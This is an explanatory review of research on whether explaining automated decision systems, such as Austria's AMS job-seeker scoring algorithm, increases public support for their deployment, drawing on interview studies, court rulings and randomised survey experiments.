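# Explaining automated decision systems to the public: effects on support for deployment, and whether understanding leads to acceptance

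## What is being explained, and what counts as acceptance

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or gives officials a score or recommendation to use in making them. Employment services use these systems to estimate job-seekers' prospects, immigration authorities use them to sort visa applications, and lenders use them to rate borrowers. Many people expect the public to accept these systems once it understands them. Researchers have looked for that effect, but they have explained different things to people and measured different kinds of acceptance, and a result about one kind is often cited later as evidence about another.

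An invented case helps to distinguish them. A regional benefits agency wants to score everyone who claims housing support. The score, from 0 to 100, estimates how likely a claim is to contain an error or a false statement. A private company built the formula from the agency's past investigations. The formula uses household size, recent changes of address and how often paperwork arrived late. Officials would see the scores and choose which claims to check. Before starting, the agency puts a twelve-page explanation on its website and asks residents to vote yes or no on going ahead.

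This is an automated decision system even though the officials would still pick the claims themselves. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal rules apply to software that replaces or assists human judgement, even where an officer makes the final decision. This holds for any technique, including a points formula written by hand and machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data. A program that only enforces an age limit of 18 set by regulation is not covered, because applying that limit takes no judgement.

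Most of the residents who vote are lay people, meaning people without expert knowledge of algorithms. Some are also decision subjects, the people the system would make decisions about, which here means anyone who claims housing support. Lay people may still know the field in which a system is used. For *Better Together?* (2024), an interview study of an Austrian system that scores job-seekers, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues recruited job counsellors, job trainers and people looking for work, none of whom had expert knowledge of algorithms.

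### System explanations and decision explanations

The twelve pages on the website are a system explanation, which describes how the whole system works, what data it uses, who runs it and why. Suppose the agency goes ahead, and a claimant called Ines gets a letter saying officials will check her claim because her score was 71, mostly due to two changes of address. The letter is a decision explanation, which describes why the system reached one particular result. Computer scientists often call system explanations "global" and decision explanations "local".

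*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) makes the same distinction in its analysis of what European data protection law requires, and adds a point about timing. An organisation can explain only the system before a decision is made, but can explain both the system and the decision afterwards. The paper allows one exception, for simple models that the organisation discloses in full, because people can work out beforehand how the formula would treat a given case. A vote on deployment comes before any real decisions, so voters have to rely on an explanation of the system, perhaps with some made-up examples. Experiments on decision explanations mostly show how people respond to a single result, which is quite different from the question the agency put to its residents.

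Schmude and colleagues sort what system explanations can cover into four categories: data (what the records contain and where they fall short), system details (which features count, and how much), usage (who operates the system and how) and context (who is responsible for it, and what they want from it). A newspaper story about the agency's plan would probably include the official aim and a critic's reply. Factual background is the information about a system's data, weights, use, purpose and origin that news coverage usually leaves out. For the agency's system, it might include that late paperwork counts twice as much as household size, or that most of the past investigations began with anonymous tip-offs.

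*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation for automated decisions. An "input influence" letter would list the factors that moved Ines's score, with the size and direction of each. A "sensitivity" letter would tell her what would have had to be different, for example that with one fewer address change she would have stayed below the threshold. A "case-based" letter would describe a similar past claimant whose claim turned out to contain an error. A "demographic" letter would give the share of claimants in her age group whom officials had selected. None of the four would tell her who commissioned the system or give her much help in deciding whether it should exist.

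### What studies measure

Researchers have used at least seven outcomes, and "acceptance" can serve as a loose name for most of them.

| Outcome | Meaning | A question for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding | How well a person answers questions or solves tasks about the system | Can a claimant correct the data behind the score? (marked right or wrong) |
| Self-reported understanding | How well a person says they understand the system | How well do you understand the system, from 1 to 5? |
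| Trust | Willingness to rely on the system, or on the people who run it | Would you rely on the score to find the right claims? |
| Perceived fairness | The belief that a process or its result is fair | Was the process fair? |
| Decision acceptance | Willingness to go along with one result | Will you go along with the check on your claim? |
| Perceived legitimacy | The belief that an authority or procedure has the right to decide | Does the agency have the right to select claims this way? |
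| Support for deployment | The judgement that an organisation should put the system into use | Should the agency go ahead, yes or no? |

Ines read all twelve pages before the vote. She can answer every factual question about the system, yet she rates her understanding at 2, because reading the pages made her realise how much about the weights she could not follow. She thinks the agency has every right to check claims but doubts that the score finds the right ones, and she voted no. When the letter comes, she goes along with the check, partly because an appeal would take months. Her neighbour Paul skimmed the first page, rates his understanding at 5 and gets most of the questions wrong. He voted yes because he thinks the agency is honest. A researcher who recorded only decision acceptance would count Ines as a success for the system. If the study recorded only self-reported understanding,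 Paul would seem better informed than Ines.

Ines's low rating of herself is plausible. A participant in the interview study *Information That Matters* (2024) reported understanding a system less well after receiving explanations than before, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A self-rating depends partly on how much a person believes there is to know, and an explanation can change that belief. Tests avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide what to test. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the Austrian system, used a scheme from education research in which a person who understands a subject can explain it, interpret it, apply it, take a wider perspective on it, empathise with views they find odd, and reflect on their own assumptions. A short quiz on whether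 claimants can appeal tests only a small part of this.

Perceived fairness differs from fairness as computer scientists usually define it. A formal criterion such as demographic parity requires a system to give favourable results to different groups at the same rate, and an auditor can check this without asking anyone's opinion. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, stress that a system may meet such a criterion and still seem unjust to the people it affects. Binns and colleagues divide perceived fairness into four categories, drawn from psychological research on how people judge human decision-makers: procedural justice (was the process sound?), distributive justice (did people get what they deserved?), interactional justice (did the decision-maker treat the person with dignity?) and informational justice (were the reasons candid and thorough?).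 Ines could think the process was unfair but the check on her claim was deserved, or the reverse.

Binns and colleagues measured informational justice by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made". Another researcher could report the same answer as self-reported understanding. In early trials, they noticed that people tended to treat the fairness questions as an indirect way of asking whether they agreed with the decision, so they asked about agreement separately first. Without a precaution like this, a fairness score may partly reflect whether people liked the result.

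Trust is the least precise of the seven because people can trust the software, the company that built it or the agency, and questionnaires do not always specify which. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, define legitimacy more precisely, as a quality of an authority, law or institution that leads people to feel obliged to accept its directives. Someone who puts up with a check for fear of losing the rent money has accepted the decision without seeing the agency as legitimate.

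### The chain from explanation to support

The expectation that understanding leads to acceptance has two causal steps. Explanation must raise understanding, and that understanding must raise support for deployment. Statisticians call this mediation, which MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, defines as one thing influencing another through an intermediate link. If residents who received the twelve pages voted yes more often than residents who did not, it would take separate evidence to show that understanding was the reason, because people may think better of an agency that publishes twelve pages whether or not they read them.

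One source of the hypothesis is the deficit model from research on public attitudes to science. Surveys in the 1980s found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, at a time when scientists and governments were worried about public scepticism and its possible effect on research budgets. Many of them linked the scepticism to the lack of knowledge. The deficit model holds that resistance to a technology rests on ignorance, superstition and fear, so people who understood the science would move closer to the experts' opinion (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008, *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*). Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, identify two assumptions behind the model, that people process information rationally and that everyone who receives the same facts will interpret them in the same way. They suspect that the model appeals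 to policymakers partly because it offers more information as the remedy for every controversy. An official at the benefits agency who thought this way would assume that people voted no because they had not read the explanation.

The analogy with science is imperfect. Survey researchers measured science knowledge with true-or-false statements such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria". In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo warn against extending conclusions about that kind of knowledge to all information, including facts about risks and benefits or about whether the people in charge deserve trust. An explanation of an automated system contains many such facts and little textbook science, so the deficit model's record in science surveys cannot settle whether explaining automated decisions increases support for them.

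The other source is procedural justice theory. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this line of research in the 1970s by asking students to judge different ways of settling a dispute. The theory's central claim is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the procedure seems fair and the authority gives reasons. According to Tyler and Mentovich, people look for a chance to put their side before the decision, rules they can follow, neutral officials, consistency from one person to the next, and respectful treatment. They count explaining the decision as part of both fair decision-making and treating people properly. Researchers on explanations have also had to distinguish between giving any explanation and giving an adequate one, as the pooled analysis *To justify or excuse?* (2003) does.

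People often cite the two theories together, but the theories describe different routes to acceptance. Under the deficit model, Ines has to learn something. Under procedural justice theory, the agency's effort to give her reasons could lead her to accept the check by increasing perceived fairness and legitimacy, even if she could not pass a test on those reasons afterwards. The theory grew out of research on people in disputes or dealing with the police and the courts, whereas a resident voting on a plan has not yet received a decision. Applying it to support for deployment therefore takes an extra inference. An explanation also provides only part of what the theory calls for. Thibaut and Walker put great weight on process control, a person's influence over the evidence and arguments, which twelve pages on a website do not provide.

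Another prediction, contrary to both of these, is that knowledge sharpens objections. A resident who has only seen the headline may vaguely dislike the idea of computers judging people. After reading the explanation, she can point out that the score counts changes of address, that evicted tenants change address more than others, and that the agency will therefore check them more. Lindermayr and colleagues propose that people judge fairness mainly against their own picture of how a system works. If so, correcting that picture could make the system seem more fair or less fair, depending on how it actually works. The reasoning that Binns and colleagues take from justice research also allows for either result, because a thorough explanation helps people assess whether a procedure is just, and they may conclude that it is not.

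Allum and colleagues discuss two versions of the rival view in the science literature. The first is that citizens of rich societies no longer idealise science, and learning more about it can make them sceptical as easily as hopeful. The second is that knowledge strengthens opinions without pushing them in any particular direction. This effect is easy to miss because average support stays the same if half the residents become firmer supporters and half become firmer opponents.

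### How researchers study the question

To find out beforehand what its twelve pages would do, the agency could commission a randomised vignette experiment, in which several hundred people read a short written scenario (the vignette) and chance decides who also gets the explanation. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough gap in their votes shows the effect of the explanation, though on people who are imagining the system and have nothing to lose by it. MacCoun makes the fair point that such artificial settings are a reason to check the result elsewhere, but do not show that it fails elsewhere. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical systems that differ in, say, accuracy, cost, human review and whether claimants get reasons. Their choices show how much of one feature they would trade for another, but not how their opinions change when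 they learn how a system works.

The agency could also convene a citizens' jury, a small group that broadly resembles the population and spends some days hearing witnesses, asking questions and arguing before it makes a recommendation. A jury can show where opinion settles when people have time and help. It cannot easily separate the effect of the information from the effect of the discussion or of being listened to, and members may go along with the group to avoid conflict. Case histories of real systems involve people with actual benefits or visas at stake, which all these methods lack. But real disclosures tend to coincide with press coverage, lawsuits or an election, and nobody can observe the same city without the disclosure.

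In a before-and-after interview, a researcher gives a lay person roughly what a newspaper would report, asks for a vote, explains the system, and asks again. The interviewer learns who changes their mind and why, in far more detail than a questionnaire allows. But with a few dozen participants and usually no comparison group, the method cannot reliably estimate how many people in a population would switch, and a changed vote may be partly due to the conversation or the extra time to think. Schmude and colleagues, who used this design with 43 people, say they did not intend their ratings to support general inferences.

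## Interviews before and after explanation: the Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Schmude and colleagues gave their 43 participants explanations of a system from Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS). Its official name is the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, but most people call it the AMS algorithm. The agency wanted it to estimate each job-seeker's chance of finding work so that counsellors could direct training and other support more efficiently. Schmude's group has used the algorithm in three studies. In the largest, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, participants voted on whether the agency should introduce it, spent 40 minutes with explanations of how it worked, and voted again.

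### How the algorithm scored a job-seeker

The algorithm used a person's sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments and occupation, as well as the job market around the local job centre. It counted care duties only for women. It also used the person's recent history: how much they had worked in the past four years, how often and for how long they had been registered as unemployed, and which support measures they had taken up. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), noted that it left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing.

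A private company built the formula with logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The method takes the records of past job-seekers and finds the weights that best fit who got work and who did not. Each weight measures how far an attribute raises or lowers the score compared with a baseline person. In a version of the formula that the company published in 2018, the baseline is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, compulsory schooling only, no health impairment and a service-sector occupation, in an area with a good job market. He starts with 0.10 points. A woman loses 0.14 points, and another 0.15 if she has care duties. Being between 30 and 49 costs 0.13, a health impairment costs 0.67, and having worked less than 75% of the past four years costs 0.74. An apprenticeship adds 0.28. A standard formula then turns the total, x, into a probability:

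chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

| Person | Total points (x) | Chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline man | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman, otherwise the same | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties, otherwise the same | −0.19 | 45% |
| Harald G. | −1.16 | 24% |

For their study, Schmude and colleagues invented Harald G., a 49-year-old waiter. He has completed an apprenticeship, has a bad knee, and has been out of work for long periods.

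The agency planned to calculate two scores for each job seeker. The short-term score was the chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months, and the long-term score was the chance of at least six months' work within two years. People with a short-term score above 66% would go into the high group, people with a long-term score below 25% into the low group, and everyone else into the medium group.

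The medium group was to get most of the support, according to *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a report on the Austrian news site VOL.AT. The agency wanted to place people in the high group in jobs quickly. People in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training, according to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on the marketing trade site PPC Land. A lower score could therefore help or harm a job-seeker. If a woman lost points for her sex, she might move from the high group to the medium group and get more support, or from the medium group to the low group and lose access to the specialist training.

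Counsellors would see the result and discuss it with the job-seeker. They could overrule it but had to give a reason, and they had to record any disagreement the job-seeker had with their assessment.

### Why Austria stopped it

Schmude and colleagues cite warnings in earlier reports that counsellors might rely too much on the score or hesitate to overrule it. Critics also expected the algorithm to discriminate against marginalised groups, who would have no way to contest the system itself. A different objection, about data protection law, stopped the system.

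The agency had worked on the algorithm since 2016 and planned to make counsellors use it from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the agency could show a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that employment law set the agency's goals but did not authorise it to profile people in this way. It also argued that the rules leaving the final decision to counsellors were internal and did not bind the agency, so some decisions might in practice rest on the score alone.

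The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that ruling aside three years later. The higher court relied on a new judgment of the European Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Under that judgment, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else's decision largely depends on it, even when a person makes the final choice. The higher court told the lower court to reconsider the case because nobody had established how counsellors would use the algorithm's result.

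On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment agency, finding that the involvement of counsellors was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", as quoted by PPC Land. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a database entry from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. The entry also says that the decision supports the "continued use" of the tool, but the employment agency had to delete everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, told the press that it would not revive the project.

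Kopf also complained of public prejudgment and hostility to technology, a view close to the deficit model. The study by Schmude and colleagues is a small test of that idea on the system Kopf was defending.

### What the participants did

The researchers met eight focus groups of three to five people, labelled A to H, and interviewed another twelve people individually. Four groups came from job counselling, job training or social work, and two were mainly job-seekers. Group A consisted of four retired volunteers, and the members of Group D had looked for work in the past.

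Participants first read a one-page mock newspaper article, modelled on a real Austrian report and headlined "Unemployed to be rated by algorithm". It described the three groups and their thresholds, and reported that employers backed the plan while a union representative was more cautious. It mentioned age, nationality, education, work history and the local job market, but not sex or care duties. Participants then rated their understanding from 1 to 5, answered yes or no when asked whether the system should be introduced, and rated how certain they were.

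The explanations consisted of 36 questions and answers, each on its own sheet of paper. There were nine sheets each on data, system details, usage and context, written at three levels of detail. Participants started with the basic sheets and could ask for any of the others. The basic sheets showed the weights only roughly, with plus and minus signs, and the exact weights were at the next level of detail.

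They then answered four questions about Harald: whether he could change the data held about him (yes), which group he would be in (low), what support he would get (stabilising measures and closer supervision, but no training courses) and whether he could appeal (no). Focus groups had 15 minutes to read, 15 for the questions and 10 to reach a joint decision. People on their own had 20 minutes to read and 20 for the questions. At the end everyone rated their understanding and voted again. Focus group members cast this vote individually and anonymously, on slips of paper dropped into a container.

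### Thirteen people changed their vote

Overall support for deployment barely changed. Fourteen of the 43 participants voted yes before the explanations and 13 did afterwards. But 13 people switched their vote, seven from yes to no and six from no to yes.

| | Yes before | Yes after | Switched to no | Switched to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups (31 people) | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Single interviews (12 people) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
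| All (43 people) | 14 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

A split of seven to six would have been among the most likely results if each of the 13 had tossed a coin to decide which way to move. Schmude and colleagues write that participants often changed their decision because they were disillusioned about the algorithm's supposed merits. This explanation fits several of the people who moved to no, but almost as many moved to yes, and Schmude and colleagues say less about them.

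The interviews don't support Kopf's view either. Twenty-nine people opposed the algorithm after reading only a short, fairly balanced article, and 23 of them still opposed it after 40 minutes of background. Certainty changed more than the vote count. Twenty people were more certain of their second vote than of their first, 8 were less certain and 15 were equally certain.

Seven of the eight focus groups decided against deployment. In four of them (C, D, E and H), every member had voted no at the start. Group G began evenly divided and also decided no. The other three groups each began with a lone dissenter and ended up adopting that person's position. Group B had one opponent among four members and Group F had one among five, and both decided no. Group A had one supporter among four and decided yes. The starting majority therefore did not always determine a group's decision, though three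 groups are far too few to establish a general pattern.

A group's joint decision can also differ from its members' private views. In Group F, three of the five members voted yes in private both before and after the discussion, yet the group decided no. In each of Groups C, D and E, one person switched from no to yes while the group decided no, so pressure to conform cannot easily explain those three votes. D3, who made this switch in Group D, had argued that human decisions are always subjective and that an algorithm could give a person a starting point to build on. D1 replied that this field had no unalterable facts to start from. The group ran out of time without agreeing and decided by majority.

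Support fell among professionals but not among job-seekers. In the four groups from counselling, training and social work, five of 16 people voted yes at first and two at the end. In the two groups of job-seekers, four of eight voted yes both times. The professionals may have been better able to picture how the score would work in an office, or the job-seekers may have learned less from the sheets. One job-seeker, E2, compared the language to that of letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context."

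### B3 and the weights

B3, a 46-year-old social counsellor, is the clearest case of a fact changing a vote. B3 voted yes after reading the article, because the algorithm seemed likely to take some work off the agency's staff. After looking at the weights, B3 told the group, "I was really shocked at what was in there". B3 thought it was no longer acceptable to favour men over women and to count care duties only against women. B3 also pointed out that Harald got points for an apprenticeship he could no longer use, and voted no with more certainty than before.

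Asked about the change afterwards, B3 said that "you think you understand something when you see it in the media". People have a political opinion without the background information, B3 said, and once they get it "you can have a completely different opinion". B3 is describing the idea of factual background. This account also fits the interview, since the article had not mentioned sex or care duties, and B3 gave these as the reason for the change.

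The size of the weights seems to have mattered little. Being a woman with care duties lowers the baseline person's chance of work from 52% to 45%. In the published formula, a weak local job market subtracts over 0.8 points, which alone lowers the baseline man's chance to about 33%. B3 objected to which attributes counted, and presumably would still have objected if their weights had been halved.

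Someone else could accept the same facts and vote yes. Logistic regression gives women a negative weight when women with otherwise similar records found work less often. A supporter could argue that using this weight acknowledges a disadvantage without approving of it, that a counsellor who knows about the disadvantage can do something about it, and that a lower score sometimes brings more support. B3 saw ideology in the parameters, and counting care duties only for women was certainly a choice. People reading the sheets might ask whether an agency should use such a formula even if it predicts well, but the answer depends on their values as well as the facts in the sheets.

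B3 shared the new facts with the others in conversation. B2, who had been sceptical but in favour, called B3's points "strong arguments" and thanked B3 for working through the numbers in the question about Harald's group. B2 and B4 moved from yes to no. Three of the seven switches to no came from this one discussion, in which one person had found the decisive information. Schmude and colleagues wonder how the discussion would have gone if B3 had argued for the algorithm.

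### Group A and the wish to agree

Group A began with three votes against and one in favour, from A3. The group read mostly about the data and paid little attention to the sheets on features and weights, which had mattered a lot to B3. All four were retired, and A1 said the algorithm would not affect them any more.

A3 argued in favour, saying that even a system with mistakes was better than sitting opposite a counsellor who did not like you. A2 sided with A3 and thought such systems were coming whether people wanted them or not. A1 agreed to say yes "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". A4 also said yes, though leaning towards no.

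Schmude and colleagues compare this with groupthink, the tendency of a group to put agreement ahead of examining the options, but they hesitate to use the word because the members voiced their doubts openly. A1 and A4 could have gone back to no on their anonymous slips, but both wrote yes, which makes the case harder to interpret. They may have been persuaded after all, or they may have felt bound by what they had just said aloud. Three of the six switches to yes came from this group, and at least one of those three people denied having changed their mind.

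The only two people who switched in single interviews, S5 and S11, both moved to no, and S11 was much less certain than before. "I'm still missing so much information", S11 explained, in particular about how tedious it would be for counsellors to disagree with the system. S11 had asked for more sheets than almost anyone else in the study. The explanations led S11 to vote no by showing how many questions remained, whereas B3 had found something to object to.

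### What the switchers understood

The people who moved to yes scored lower on understanding the algorithm than those who moved to no, the opposite of what we would expect if better understanding led to support.

| Average | Switched to no (7 people) | Switched to yes (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about Harald, out of 4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Self-reported understanding before (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 2.7 |
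| Self-reported understanding after (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Two of the four questions about Harald had two possible answers and two had three, so a person answering at random would average about 1.7 correct. The people who moved to yes did slightly worse than that, but this doesn't show that understanding turns people against the algorithm. People interviewed alone generally did better than those in groups, and without S5 and S11, who got everything right, the average for those who moved to no drops to 1.8. Groups also often worked on the answers together, so the scores are not independent and the comparison is in effect between a few conversations.

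Group H, a team of job trainers and administrators who knew each other well, got all four answers right. The other 26 people in focus groups averaged 1.8 correct answers, barely better than guessing. Group G had an intelligent discussion and still went wrong. Its members all had experience in the field, but they could not find the exact weights or see why the rough version differed from the full calculation. They estimated Harald's chance by comparing him with another fictional job-seeker who had 30%, and placed him above 25%, although the published weights put him just below.

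Having the explanations in front of them did not guarantee that participants absorbed them. But the four questions did not cover everything that mattered to the vote. None covered sex or care duties, so a participant could have got all four wrong and still known the fact that changed B3's mind.

Self-reported understanding followed a different pattern. The seven participants who switched to no had rated their understanding very highly after reading the article, and four of them gave a lower rating at the end. Among those who switched to yes, two ratings rose and four stayed the same. The two groups' final ratings were almost equal. Across the whole study, 20 ratings did not change, 12 rose and 11 fell, even though participants often said in conversation that they now understood the system better. Schmude and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the pile of sheets, which had shown people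 how much there was to know. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to what participants learned, a problem that also affects much larger studies.

### Other reasons for the changes

The study had no comparison group, so some people may have switched just because they had 40 more minutes to think. The focus groups also held a discussion and made a joint decision before the second vote, so we can't separate the effect of the sheets from that of other people. Randomised experiments on news and facts can separate these effects.

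The mock article was a weak substitute for real media exposure. Real readers follow a story over weeks in a newspaper they have chosen, and they also see headlines, comments and friends' opinions. Participants read one carefully written page minutes before they voted. Some may also have remembered the actual Austrian debate, in which case their first vote reflected more than the article. B3's remark about the media describes one person's experience, but the study did not measure how opinions formed by real coverage respond to facts.

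The researchers also had to choose which facts to present. One sheet compared two fictional job-seekers, Martin and Schifteh. Schifteh had a degree and worked in IT, and the algorithm gave her a 30% chance of finding work. Martin had only compulsory schooling and worked as a cleaner, and his chance was 52%. "That's bad, the two of them", said a member of Group G. The published weights suggest that most of the gap came from the weak job market around Schifteh's job centre, and only about three percentage points from her sex. The comparison is accurate, but an equally accurate comparison of two other job-seekers would have left a different impression.

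The same applies to appeals. Participants said they especially valued being told that job-seekers could not contest decisions. According to PPC Land, the 2025 court ruling describes an ombudsman in every office for complaints about assessments, and staff who could check a score if a counsellor doubted it. A complaint is weaker than an appeal, so the two accounts can both be right. An explanation written by the agency would surely have mentioned the ombudsman first.

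The researchers did not contact participants again, so it is not known whether B3 still opposed the algorithm a month later or whether A1 returned to opposing it. Participants came from one region, many were recruited through civil society organisations and an employment agency, and eleven of the twelve people interviewed alone had a university education. The interviews do show that new facts can change a person's vote on deployment in either direction, even among people given the same set of sheets.

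### The two companion studies

In the group's 2023 study, 30 people judged the fairness of the same algorithm after receiving an explanation as a text, a conversation or an interactive display. The study did not test whether explanation changes support for deployment. Participants engaged with the system emotionally as well as analytically, and how fair they found it depended partly on how each of them had come to understand it. That fits the later interviews, in which B3 and A3 had access to the same material and came away with opposite views.

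In *Information That Matters*, the 24 participants had to ask for the information they wanted. Half considered the AMS algorithm, and half considered a wristband for older people that tracks sleep, movement and eating and raises an alarm when the wearer falls. Each participant imagined taking part in a small referendum and had 30 minutes to question the researcher, who answered from prepared public information and tried not to convey an opinion. Participants had a list of sample questions to draw on for the last 15 minutes, and they voted once, at the end.

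Five people voted for the algorithm and six against, with one vote missing. The wristband got eleven votes in favour and one against, from a care worker. The procedure was the same for both, so talking to a researcher for half an hour does not by itself make people sceptical. But the topics and participants differed. Most of the people who judged the wristband were retired and lived in one apartment complex, and the benefit of quick help after a fall is easy to see. Nobody voted before hearing the answers, so it is unclear how much the answers contributed to either result.

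The study's most useful finding here is that people who saw high risks in a system asked why anyone wanted to introduce it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. People thus had opinions before they received information, not only afterwards. If an agency publishes a long explanation and lets residents choose what to read, opponents may read about the agency's motives while supporters read about the software. A later survey could then find that the two groups know different things, even if reading changed no one's mind.

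## Randomised experiments on news framing and factual information

The Austrian interviews could not separate the effect of the facts from the effects of discussion and extra time to think. Randomised experiments can.

Several teams have run randomised experiments on the use of AI in public decisions. Information changes people's support, usually in whichever direction it points. The experiments only partly answer the harder question of whether it can overturn an opinion that someone took from the news, as the counsellor B3 described.

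### Expert comments and an algorithmic boss

In *The Politics of Using AI in Policy Implementation*, Margalit and Raviv (2026) followed 1,502 American workers through three surveys. They recruited the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and presented the experiment as a series of ordinary jobs.

The first survey, in February 2023, covered various social issues and paid $0.80. Workers rated how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a person for decisions such as where police patrol, who gets parole or food stamps, and which visa applications to approve. They were generally opposed, especially when the decision was a punishment.

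Workers could then apply for another task. Rating comments paid $3 and cataloguing short texts paid $1, and the advertisement recommended the rating job to people who were good at "seeing the bigger picture". Three days later, workers were told which job they had got and whether a computer algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen it for them. Some were told they were suitable for the better-paid job and others that they were not. In fact, the jobs were assigned at random and involved exactly the same work.

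For that work, each person read eight comments, rated them from very negative to very positive, and explained which was the most persuasive. Some workers read seven favourable expert predictions about AI and one unfavourable one, others read seven unfavourable and one favourable, and a placebo group read predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer invited everyone to a survey that repeated the questions about algorithms in government.

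Having an algorithm as a boss made no difference to these opinions. Margalit and Raviv combined eight policy questions into an index, and the estimated effect on it ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. Workers who got the worse job from the algorithm did not become more opposed to algorithms in government either. Yet workers with an algorithmic boss did notice it. Almost three-quarters of them remembered it in the last survey, and as a group they were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. One complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally", though complaints about human bosses ("Daniel is clueless about me") could be just as blunt.

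However, only $2 was at stake, and the boss was a private employer. A claimant who lost a month's rent because of a government score might well connect the experience with government policy. Margalit and Raviv suggest repeating the study with decisions about visas, permits or benefits.

Compared with placebo comments about fashion, favourable comments about AI raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the index. Workers who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions also changed on using AI for food stamps and homeless shelters, but hardly changed on parole or restraining orders, where initial support was lowest.

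Whether the fashion comments were cheerful or gloomy made no difference, so a good mood does not explain the increase. Comments about AI also had no effect on workers' opinions about background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards.

Margalit and Raviv also tested for motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept only information that suits one's existing views. Sceptics became more supportive after reading the favourable comments, which motivated reasoning would have led them to ignore. Workers who were initially favourable became less so after reading about the risks. Sceptics who read about the risks barely changed their views, perhaps because they had already considered those risks.

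These results are awkward for the deficit model, which predicts that people become more supportive as they learn more, because in this experiment whether support rose or fell depended on what they learned. A defender of the model could reply that the workers learned few facts. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), a university press summary, calls the comments "new, objective information", but they were experts' predictions, and Margalit and Raviv had selected them seven to one for their tone. No comment described the data or weights of a system that a government was about to introduce. The closest to factual background was a warning that a system with no data on race may still discriminate, because neighbourhood and job history are related to race. Nobody read a balanced set, so the experiment cannot show how a fair account of AI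 would affect support.

The workers' explanations give some idea of what persuaded them. In the favourable group, 26% chose a comment about AI's accuracy and 21% chose one about safety at work. Only 7% chose the comment that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired and emotional. A3, in the Austrian Group A, had made a similar argument. In the unfavourable group, the most popular comments were about racial discrimination (25.5%) and about judging individuals from data on groups (23%).

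The change lasted for days, which is longer than most survey experiments can show. (The last survey came within a week of the task, not "weeks later" as in King's College London's summary.) Opinions may have been unusually easy to change at the time. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ in their attitudes. Margalit and Raviv expect people to become less open to information if the parties take sides, as happened with climate change and vaccination.

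### Benefits, risks and the feeling of control

The comments in the American experiment were about AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) described particular uses to 1,201 people in the United Kingdom, 1,198 of whom were included in the analysis. They recruited participants from the online panel Prolific, matching the population on sex, age and political affiliation, and registered their predictions beforehand.

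Each person read three vignettes in random order, one about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail, where a court decides whether a defendant can stay out of jail before trial. Chance determined which of five versions they got each time. One version described human officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it with various benefits. The other three repeated the benefits and added a paragraph about a risk:

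- **Dependency:** the agency has lost so many experts that it can no longer manage without the AI.
- **Contestability:** people have great difficulty challenging a wrong decision.
- **Assessability:** nobody outside the manufacturer knows how the AI decides.

After each vignette, people rated how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

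| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and contestability problems | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and assessability problems | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, as the researchers had predicted. It also lowered people's sense of control by about a third of a point, even though the text contained nothing negative about the AI. A government that measured only trust would have missed this drop. Each of the risk paragraphs left trust about a point lower than the benefits version did, and also lower than the version with no AI.

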